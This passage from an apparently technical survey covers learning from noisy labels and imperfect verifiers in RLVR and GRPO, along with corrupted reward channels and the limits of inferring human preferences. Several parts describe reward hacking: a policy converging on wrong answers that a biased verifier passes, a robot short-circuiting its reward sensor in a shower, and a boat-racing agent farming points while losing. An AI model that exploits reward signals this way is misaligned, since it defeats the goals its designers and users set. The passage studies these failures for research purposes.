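The uncorrected networks did about as the theory predicts. In the first two data sets, the corruption affects half of the ten classes, and the wrong label is more common than the right one in each of those, so a network that learns the most common label gets about half of the images right. Forward correction recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Backward correction did much worse on the deeper networks, although it has the stronger guarantee. On CIFAR-100 with a flip rate of 0.2, its accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 63.5% for no correction. When Patrini and colleagues estimated $T$ from the noisy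 labels, the accuracy of forward correction on MNIST fell to 65%, a problem discussed in a later section.

They also tested the corrections on a million clothing photographs whose labels contained real errors, estimating $T$ from 50,000 images that also had curated labels. The corrections hardly helped, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. The same network reached 75.2% when trained only on the 50,000 curated labels, and 80.4%, the best result, when trained first with forward correction and then on the curated labels. The corrections may have helped so little because a single matrix $T$ describes the real errors badly, since an unusual shirt is easier to mislabel than a typical one.

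### Error rates that vary from item to item

If the rates depend on the item, so does the straight line:

$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho_0(x)-\rho_1(x))\,\eta(x) + \rho_0(x).$$

A learner that knew both rates for every item could still invert it. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, ask what is possible without them. Suppose first that the two rates are equal for each item, $\rho_0(x) = \rho_1(x) = f(x)$, with $f(x)$ always below one half. Then

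$$\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2f(x))\left(\eta(x)-\tfrac12\right),$$

and $\tilde\eta$ is on the same side of one half as $\eta$ for every item. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on noisy labels therefore also makes the fewest on true ones. For any other classifier, the excess error on true labels is at most $1/(1-2f_{\max})$ times the excess on noisy labels, where $f_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate of any item. If that is 0.4, the factor is 5.

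Label errors can change the order of the items, as they do for the two films. Film A is better, but its share of "liked" reports is 0.58 and B's is 0.74, so a recommender that picks the film with the higher share picks the wrong one. A classifier that predicts whether most viewers like a film is still right about both, because both shares are above one half.

Other cut-offs fail for the same reason. A doctor who wants to follow up every patient with a risk above 20% needs the rule $\tilde\eta(x) > 0.2 + 0.6 f(x)$. The cut-off is 0.2 for patients whose labels are always right and 0.38 for those whose labels flip 30% of the time, so no single cut-off works for every patient.

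Menon and colleagues find that the order does survive if labels are noisiest for the most ambiguous items, those with $\eta$ near one half, and get steadily more reliable towards both ends. Their condition also covers unequal rates, as long as both depend on a score that ranks the items correctly and $\rho_1 - \rho_0$ never increases with that score. With equal rates, the order survives because $\eta - \tfrac12$ and $1-2f$ both grow as $\eta$ rises from one half towards 1, so their product grows too. As $\eta$ falls from one half towards 0, the product becomes steadily more negative. When the order survives, a learner that maximises the AUC on the noisy labels also maximises it on the true ones, given enough data. Menon and colleagues consider this pattern of noise a reasonable model of human annotation, where people make more mistakes on harder items. The films don't fit the pattern, because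 A's viewers agree more than B's but flip their answers more often.

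## Training language models on rewards from imperfect verifiers

A language model trained on marks for its own answers changes those answers as it learns, which also changes the marking errors in its training data, whereas a classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled items. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem, a *verifier* marks each one 1 or 0, and training makes answers marked 1 more likely. The verifier may be another language model, or a program that compares the final result with a reference answer or runs tests on code.

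Verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Let the latent reward $R$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be the verifier's mark. The false positive rate $\rho_0$ is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and the false negative rate $\rho_1$ is the chance that a correct answer fails.

### Policy gradients and group normalisation

A language model with parameters $\theta$ gives each possible answer $y$ to a problem $x$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. These probabilities are its *policy*. Training should raise the average latent reward $V(\theta) = E[R]$. Let $G = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the *score* of an answer, the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, differentiating the average gives

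$$\nabla V = E[R\,G].$$

The learner can therefore sample answers, multiply each score by its reward, average the results and take a small step in that direction. The probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and $E[G] = 0$. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore doesn't change the expected step, but it can reduce the step's variance.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for RLVR, samples a group of answers to the same problem and multiplies each score by

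$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the marks in the group. It also limits how far a single update can change the probabilities. Most versions add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original model. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by $s$.

### How often verifiers are wrong

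In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted verifiers' errors in grading one model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

These counts are out of all 500 answers, so they don't give $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ directly. If $m$ of the answers were correct, the language model's error rates were $\rho_1 = 81/m$ and $\rho_0 = 168/(500-m)$. Their sum is at least 0.96 whatever $m$ is, and at a sum of 1 the marks would carry no information about correctness. On this set, the language model's verdicts were either nearly uninformative or misleading.

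Cai and colleagues also cite a study in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based system rejected were correct. This figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it too differs from $\rho_1$.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured the false positive and false negative rates of three published reward models, whose scores they converted to pass or fail. The rates were 0.22 and 0.32 for one model on mathematics, 0.02 and 0.39 for another, and 0.53 and 0.23 for the third on code. They made the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by changing numbers. A policy's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

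### The verifier channel and its two corrections

Cai and colleagues treat the verifier as a *channel* with fixed error rates that sum to less than 1. The average mark of an answer is then $\rho_0 + cR$, with slope $c = 1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, the same straight line as for flipped labels. They assume that the rates are the same for every problem and answer, and that, among equally correct answers, errors are unrelated to anything else about the answer.

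Their *backward correction*, like the one for labels, inverts the line and replaces each mark by

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.3$, a pass becomes 1.5 and a fail becomes −0.167, the same values that replaced the labels in the corrected logistic regression. A correct answer passes 70% of the time, so its corrected mark averages $0.7\times1.5 - 0.3\times0.167 = 1$. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its corrected mark averages $0.1\times1.5 - 0.9\times0.167 = 0$.

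*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018), by Wang, Liu and Li, introduced the idea to reinforcement learning by adapting Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased loss. For rewards with several levels, it uses a matrix of the probabilities that one level is observed as another. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends this to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

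Cai and colleagues' *forward correction* doesn't try to recover the reward. It multiplies the score of an answer by $w = \rho_1$ if the answer passes and by $w = \rho_1 - 1$ if it fails. For a correct answer, the average weight is

$$(1-\rho_1)\,\rho_1 + \rho_1(\rho_1-1) = 0,$$

and for a wrong answer it is

$$\rho_0\,\rho_1 + (1-\rho_0)(\rho_1-1) = -(1-\rho_0-\rho_1) = -c .$$

Only wrong answers therefore contribute to the expected update, which is $-c\,E[(1-R)\,G]$. Because $E[G]=0$, this equals $c\,E[R\,G] = c\,\nabla V$, so the expected update is parallel to the clean gradient. Computing the weights requires only the false-negative rate $\rho_1$, which is convenient for rule-based checkers because their errors are mostly false negatives.

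The forward weight is simply the mark minus a constant, $w = r - (1-\rho_1)$. Any other constant would give the same expected update, including zero:

$$E[r\,G] = \rho_0\,E[G] + c\,E[R\,G] = c\,\nabla V .$$

Under the channel's assumptions, the uncorrected marks already move the learner in the right direction on average, so it doesn't need to know either rate. The bandit learner could likewise use uncorrected feedback without knowing the distortion when all its options shared one increasing distortion. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the constant does not affect the expected gradient, but point out that it does affect real training, where groups are small and each update is limited.

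### What group standardisation cancels

Suppose two answers in a group of eight pass. The marks have mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433, so GRPO gives each pass an advantage of 1.73 and each fail −0.58. The backward correction with rates of 0.1 and 0.3 changes the marks to 1.5 for a pass and −0.167 for a fail, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.722. The advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58.

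This cancellation happens with every increasing affine correction $ar+b$. Subtracting the mean removes $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $a$. GRPO usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so $a$ does not cancel exactly. Subtracting the group mean alone turns the forward weights back into ordinary centred marks.

Cai and colleagues therefore do not divide by the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected mark of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they use the weights either unchanged or divided by a fixed number.

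With fixed scaling, the backward correction multiplies the ordinary centred update by $1/c$, so it works like a larger learning rate. This matters mainly because of the penalty that keeps the policy near the original model. Without a correction, the learner maximises $cV$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence, which has the same solution as clean training with a penalty coefficient of $\beta/c$. At $c = 0.6$, noise therefore has the same effect as raising the coefficient by two-thirds, and a trainer could match the correction by reducing $\beta$. In Cai and colleagues' experiments $\beta$ was only 0.001, so this effect can hardly explain large gains.

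When all answers in a group get the same mark, ordinary GRPO makes no update. The forward correction instead lowers the probability of every answer if they all failed, and raises it if they all passed. These updates average out over many samples, but may still change how the model explores.

Standardisation also causes noise to shift the emphasis away from problems that the model has nearly mastered. El Mansouri and colleagues show that noise multiplies a problem's GRPO gradient by $c\,\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the latent reward and of the mark. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the factor is 0.61 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.28 for one it solves 95% of the time. To undo this, they estimate the latent variance by subtracting the part that the flips add, and divide by the square root of this estimate instead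 of $s$.

### Does noise only slow training down?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how GRPO changes the share $p$ of wrong answers to a problem. On average, correct answers have an advantage that is $c/\tilde\sigma(p)$ higher than that of wrong ones. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, small steps of size $\eta$ give

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{c}{\tilde\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

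If $c$ is positive, $p$ falls to zero however noisy the marks are. If $c$ is zero, $p$ has no systematic trend, and if $c$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. A problem that the model never solves stays unsolved in every case, because at $p=1$ there are no correct answers to reinforce.

El Mansouri and colleagues reach the less favourable conclusion that noise makes the final policy strictly worse. The results differ because of the penalty. With $\beta > 0$, training stops where the pull of the reward balances the pull towards the original model, and noise weakens the pull of the reward. Rad and colleagues also find such a balance point when they add the penalty.

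They tested the theory on Python programming with $\beta = 0$. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, flipping the unit tests' verdicts at set rates. They averaged the results over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| $\rho_0$ | $\rho_1$ | $c$ | Problems solved after training |
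|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at $c=0$ is clear. The runs are too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $c$. The equation accounts for this at the start of training. With 87% of answers wrong, $\tilde\sigma$ is about 0.44 when 70% of wrong answers pass, but only 0.19 when 70% of correct answers fail, so learning starts about 2.3 times faster with false negatives. Near the end of training, false negatives slow learning more, since the share of wrong answers falls like $1/t$ with them and like $1/t^2$ without them.

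### Corrections under injected noise

Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They tested the models on six problem sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), with 16 answers per problem and five random seeds.

The first experiment flipped clean marks with $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$. It compared both corrections with the untrained model, training on clean marks (the "oracle") and uncorrected training. On the Qwen and Llama models, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to the oracle in the chance that at least one of eight answers was right.

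Uncorrected training also damaged abilities that it should not have affected. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. It stayed at 73.9% with clean marks and was 73.8% and 74.2% with the two corrections. A slope of 0.7 should only have slowed learning, so the collapse suggests that the uncorrected run became unstable. The corrected runs adjusted the marks and also omitted standardisation, and none of the five conditions separates the effects of these two changes. A run with uncorrected marks and the corrected runs' fixed scaling would have done so.

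El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments with Dr. GRPO come closer to such a comparison, because neither the corrected nor the uncorrected run divides by the standard deviation. The table gives percent accuracy for some of their runs on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems).

| Model and test | $\rho_0$, $\rho_1$ | Clean marks | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.3, 0.4 | 74.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
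| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 48.9 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

Correction helped in every row, but the theory doesn't predict by how much. The same error rates lowered one model's score by 0.2 points and another's by 27. Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction even did better than the version trained on clean marks, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect.

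Chance may also play a part. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried standard GRPO with corrected marks, still dividing by the standard deviation of those marks. By the cancellation argument, which they also give, this should change nothing, but accuracy changed by −0.3, −3.7 and +0.8 points in three comparisons. They read the largest drop as evidence that the variance needs correcting too, but two runs with the same update rule can differ only through randomness or implementation details. The variance-adjusted version beat uncorrected GRPO in all three comparisons, by 2.2 to 2.8 points, but each gain is smaller than the 3.7-point difference between two runs with the same update rule.

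The corrections also helped when El Mansouri and colleagues used real reward models and estimated the error rates beforehand. With Dr. GRPO, the gains were 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 points on code.

### Estimating the false negative rate through appeals

Cai and colleagues' second experiment used the real errors of a rule-based checker. To estimate $\rho_1$ during training, they send a random tenth of the rejected answers to a small language model, TinyV, for a second opinion. They call this an appeal. If TinyV overturns $n$ rejections and the share appealed is $q$, the estimated number of false negatives is $n/q$, and

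$$\hat\rho_1 = \frac{n/q}{n/q + (\text{number of passes})} .$$

Each training step involves 1,024 answers. If 400 pass, the checker has rejected 624, and TinyV rechecks about one in ten of these, or 62. If it overturns 10 of those rejections, the estimate is 100 false negatives, and $\hat\rho_1 = 100/500 = 0.2$. The learner averages this with earlier estimates, giving the newest a weight of 0.1, so that the rate can follow changes in the policy. A whole run with the smaller Qwen model needed 8,255 calls to TinyV.

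The estimate assumes that every answer the checker passes is correct and that TinyV's reversals are right. If TinyV also accepted a tenth of the 524 answers that really are wrong, the estimate would rise from 0.2 to about 0.28.

The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct, averaged over the six test sets.

| Training signal | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
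| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals without the forward correction did worse than the plain checker on three of the four models, possibly because TinyV reversed some correct rejections, creating false positives. With the full method, two models were more likely than with the plain checker to give at least one right answer in eight attempts, and the other two were slightly less likely.

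Cai and colleagues also tested the corrections with deliberately wrong rates. The backward correction got worse when they overstated the rates, which makes the denominator too small and the updates too large. Errors in $\rho_1$ hardly affected the forward correction. That is reassuring for users of the appeals procedure, but it is also to be expected if $\rho_1$ enters only through a constant that doesn't affect the average update.

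### Errors that depend on the answer

Real verifiers make systematic errors rather than random ones. A rule-based checker makes the same mistake every time it sees the same answer, and training can lead the policy towards answers the verifier misjudges. Suppose that correct answers pass 70% of the time, ordinary wrong answers never pass, and a rare kind of wrong answer passes 90% of the time. A policy starts with 40% correct answers, 50% ordinary wrong ones and 10% of the rare kind. On this mix, the verifier's false positive rate is $\rho_0 = 0.15$ and its false negative rate is $\rho_1 = 0.3$, so $c = 0.55$ and the verifier looks useful.

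With these rates, the backward correction gives correct answers an average mark of 1, ordinary wrong answers −0.27 and the rare kind of wrong answer 1.36. The average over all wrong answers is zero, as the theory predicts, but the rare kind gets the highest average mark, so the policy will eventually produce little else. By then $\rho_0$ is close to 0.9 and $c$ is negative. Updating the rates during training doesn't help, because as long as $c$ is positive the correction can't change which kind of answer has the highest average mark. Like film B in the opening example, the rare answers have their own distortion, which makes them look better than the best option.

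Cai and colleagues describe this problem with the formula

$$E[wG\mid R] = E[w\mid R]\;E[G\mid R] + \mathrm{Cov}(w, G\mid R).$$

The paper's proof works only if the covariance is zero. It isn't zero if the verifier favours some feature among equally correct or equally wrong answers and the policy can make that feature more common. The paper suggests checking whether superficial features predict the verifier's decisions and, if they do, improving the verifier or modelling error rates that vary between answers.

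They also ran a test in which the checker's errors depended on the answer's format. It rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers regardless of format. It always gave the same verdict on the same answer. The smaller Qwen model got 20.3% of answers right before training, 17.6% after training without a correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

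So the corrections can tolerate some variation in the error rates. But the test didn't include the case the objection is about, where some kind of wrong answer passes more often than correct ones. Even in the worst format, correct answers passed 55% of the time and wrong ones 20%.

### Wrong reference answers

A checker that works perfectly can still compare answers with a wrong reference. On such a problem it rejects every correct answer, so $\rho_1 = 1$, and accepts any answer that repeats the mistake. The slope for that problem is $-\rho_0$, which is never positive. The average slope over all problems can still be well above zero, but the learner then learns the right answer from some problems and a wrong one from others. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that estimating flip rates between labels doesn't suit RLVR, because wrong answers don't belong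 to a fixed list of classes.

Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from incorrect reference answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the data behind one such claim and found that 8 of 20 sampled "incorrect" references were correct. Using language models and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong references.

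Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9% lower on MATH500 after training on these than after training on clean data. Its score was about the same as when the reward checked only whether the answer was in the required format. Training on randomly chosen references made the model worse than it was before training. With half of the references wrong, five proposed improvements to GRPO, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, did about as well as plain GRPO and more than 3% worse than GRPO on clean data.

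*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that some models tolerate wrong reference answers better than others. Its experiments replaced reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the references corrupted. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, which indicates that it was learning the wrong answers about as readily as the right ones.

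Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and corrected them. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

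## What an unknown distortion leaves undetermined

The corrections for flipped labels and imperfect verifiers use known or estimated error rates. Without those rates, the same feedback may fit several different sets of true rewards. More data doesn't help the learner choose between them, because new feedback fits them all equally well.

A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the feedback determines it, so that a learner with unlimited data could work it out. A quantity is not identifiable if two sets of rewards differ in it but produce the same distribution of feedback.

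Such pairs are easy to construct if the learner knows only that the distortion $g$ is strictly increasing. Let $r$ be the latent reward and $h$ any other strictly increasing function. Then

$$g(r) = (g\circ h^{-1})\,(h(r)),$$

so a reward $r$ seen through $g$ gives the same reading as a reward $h(r)$ seen through $g \circ h^{-1}$, which is also strictly increasing. For example, readings of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64 fit rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 that a sensor squares. They also fit rewards of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64 and a perfect sensor.

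The learner can identify only what every increasing $h$ leaves unchanged. If each option always gives the same reward, the learner can identify the best option and the full order, but not the values or the differences between them. If the options are gambles, it generally can't identify any of these. In the square-root example, one option always reads 0.707, while the other reads 1 in 55% of rounds and 0 otherwise. The gamble is better if the distortion is a square root, but the certain option is better if there is no distortion. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, so even with the complete distribution of the readings, the learner can't tell which one to prefer.

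### Two worlds with the same feedback

When each option has its own unknown distortion, learning can be impossible even if rewards are yes-or-no and every distortion is increasing. Suppose that 60% of the reports on film 1 say "liked", and 50% of those on film 2. If all viewers report honestly, the true means are also 0.6 and 0.5, so film 1 is better. But the same reports would arise if a third of the viewers who disliked film 1 said they liked it, while film 2's viewers were honest. Film 1's true mean would then be 0.4, since $0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6$, and film 2 would be better.

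The reports on each film have the same distribution in both worlds, so any learner's choices do too, even if some are random. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the number of times the learner shows each film, with $N_1 + N_2 = T$. Its expected regret is $0.1\,E[N_2]$ in the honest world and $0.1\,E[N_1]$ in the flattering one. These add up to $0.1\,T$, so its expected regret is at least $0.05\,T$ in at least one of the worlds. Over 100,000 rounds, that is 5,000 satisfied viewers, the same expected loss as choosing the film by coin toss each time.

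If a service has reasons to think the honest world more likely than the flattering one, it should show film 1. But the reports will never strengthen or weaken those reasons. If it starts out thinking the honest world nine times as likely, it will still think so after a million reports.

The loss can be much larger than in this example. If the distortions can be any increasing functions, the same reports also fit true means of 0.99 and 0.01, or of 0.01 and 0.99. Any learner then loses at least $0.49\,T$ in at least one of these two cases.

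### Corrupted reward channels

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study the same problem for an agent that moves among a finite number of *states*, where its action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each state $s$ has a true reward $r(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent sees $g_s(r(s))$, where the corruption $g_s$ can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so that the sensor shows the maximum. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

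Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes a fixed grid of reward levels from 0 to 1 and an agent that has to allow for every possible reward function and every possible corruption. Any such agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which the true rewards are $1-r(s)$ and the corruptions are $x \mapsto g_s(1-x)$. The two reversals cancel, so the agent sees the same readings and acts in the same way. Suppose it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, where the best possible total is $M$ and the worst is $m$. In the mirror world it collects $t-G$, and the best possible total there is $t-m$. Its regrets are

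$$M-G \quad\text{and}\quad (t-m)-(t-G) = G-m .$$

They add up to $M-m$, the most that any agent could lose in the original world, so one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the world where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem.

Ruling out decreasing corruptions isn't enough to escape the theorem, even though the mirror image turns every increasing corruption into a decreasing one. A sensor that is stuck at one value in each state never reverses an order, yet its readings fit $r$ and $1-r$ equally well, so the same bound follows. Requiring a single strictly increasing $g$ for all states does help, because the readings then rank the states correctly, and an agent that can stay in any state can go to the best one. An agent that has to keep moving must compare different mixtures of states, and the order alone may not determine which mixture is better, just as with gambles.

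A limit on the size of the corruption would also help. If every reading were within 0.04 of the true mean, film 1 would be better in every possible world. But Everitt and colleagues point out that such a limit does not hold in any of their examples, where the corrupt reading is high and the true reward is small or zero.

They assume instead that the designers can guarantee that some states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most $q$ of the remaining, "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even so, the agent can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose there are ten risky states with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and two of them may be corrupt. An agent that trusts its readings goes to the state that reads 1. If the corrupt states are the ones that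 read 0.1 and 1, and their true rewards are swapped, the agent gets 0.1 at every step when it could have got 1.

An agent that knows about corruption and maximises its expected true reward isn't safe either. Once it has seen all the readings, it generally settles on one state, and there is a world with the same readings in which that state is worth only 0.1 and another is worth 1. This is the worst case, and such an agent may do well on average if corruption is rare and random. It does badly if corruption tends to occur in the states that agents seek out, as it does in the shower and the lagoon.

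Choosing at random among all the states with high readings gives some protection, because only a few of them can be corrupt. Under the same assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that does this loses at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

per step in the long run, where $n$ is the number of states. With two corrupt states out of 2,000, the limit is about 0.06.

### Learning about a state from elsewhere

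The shower robot learns about the shower only while standing in it, which is where its sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent can also receive information about the reward of other states. For example, the robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information, not on which state the information is about.

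Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the feedback the agent receives there. If the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, those must be the true rewards, because any other pair would mean that both states corrupt their feedback. An ordinary agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state. If it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1).

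The agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the reports are corrupt, so the agent can take a majority vote. Everitt and colleagues prove that the average regret per step of an agent that maximises expected true reward then goes to zero. The agent in their proof explores at random, and their upper bound on how long this takes grows exponentially with the number of steps between distant states, so the proof doesn't guarantee that learning is fast.

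The assumption that corruption depends only on where the agent is is plausible for a faulty sensor. But a person who is wrong about showers will give the same wrong answer in every room, and a majority vote will confirm it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken evaluations and irrational behaviour need different assumptions. For sensor faults, they expect careful human evaluations and stories about what people value to work well, because either can describe states far from the agent. Watching a person act is less reliable, since an action mainly gives information about states the person could reach within a few steps.

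### Preferences and irrationality

When a learner infers what people want from what they do, the distortion is the way people turn their wishes into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this distortion a *planner* $p$, which takes a reward function $R$ and produces a policy $\pi$, a rule for what to do in every situation. They assume the learner already knows all of $\pi$, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and ask whether the learner can infer $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$.

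Without any assumption about the planner $p$, the policy $\pi$ doesn't determine the reward $R$, because for every $R$ there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. Suppose someone watches film B instead of film A every evening. They may like B and choose sensibly, prefer A and choose badly, or have no preference and follow a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this result with Everitt and colleagues' theorem to conclude that a machine acting on what it infers risks at least half of the largest possible regret. Observing the person in enough different environments removes all the ambiguity that matters if they are known to be rational, but not if they may be irrational in unknown ways, because a different planner can account for each new observation.

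Learners usually escape such results by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They describe three explanations that fit any behaviour at all:

- The person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless.
- The person wants only to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes, and succeeds.
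- The person wants to avoid everything that $\pi$ prescribes, and always makes the worst choice.

All three explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$ for any pair $(p,R)$ that fits the behaviour, so $K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$ for some small constant $c$. A short program can build each of the three explanations from $\pi$, so each has complexity at most $K(\pi) + c'$, where $c'$ is also small. Each is therefore at most $c + c'$ more complex than the simplest pair. A short program can also reverse both the planner and the reward of any pair, so a person's real preferences and their exact opposites are about equally simple. Counting the programs' running time as well as their length doesn't exclude these explanations.

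The argument also works only if the explanation people would consider correct is noticeably more complex than these. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. In support, they note that a full account of someone's biases must include a lot of detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and even change their minds when somebody asks the questions in a different order.

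One reply is that human behaviour is complex too. If something like a planner and a reward really produces it, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain both. The three artificial explanations would then be slightly longer than the correct one, because each adds something to that program. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The counterargument is that a correct explanation also has to specify how far each action falls short of the ideal, which the shortest program for the behaviour need not do. Nobody has shown which argument is right, so the impossibility is proven for a learner that makes no assumptions about the planner, but not for one that prefers simple explanations.

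Another objection is that the argument seems to apply equally to physics. The laws of nature could be a list of everything that happens, and physicists rely on simplicity to find better laws. But a physicist can test a proposed law under new conditions, whereas the learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting already knows what the person would do under all conditions, so observing more of their behaviour can't help.

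Examining how the person makes decisions might help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the stronger one. These two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. This works only if one knows what the program's variables stand for, and a human brain has no labels giving that information.

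In this example, Alice's beliefs are part of what is unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world, like its reward, as only partly revealed by its behaviour.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem either, because what they say is also behaviour. Someone who says they watch too much television may be describing their real preference or saying what they think others want to hear. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which it can't derive from observation alone. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

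### What remains open when the choice model is known

A common normative assumption is that people choose noisily but are more likely to choose better actions. In the *Boltzmann* model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ is the action's long-run value minus that of the best action. The larger $\beta$ is, the more consistently the person chooses well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what a learner can recover under this and other models if it has unlimited data and the model is correct.

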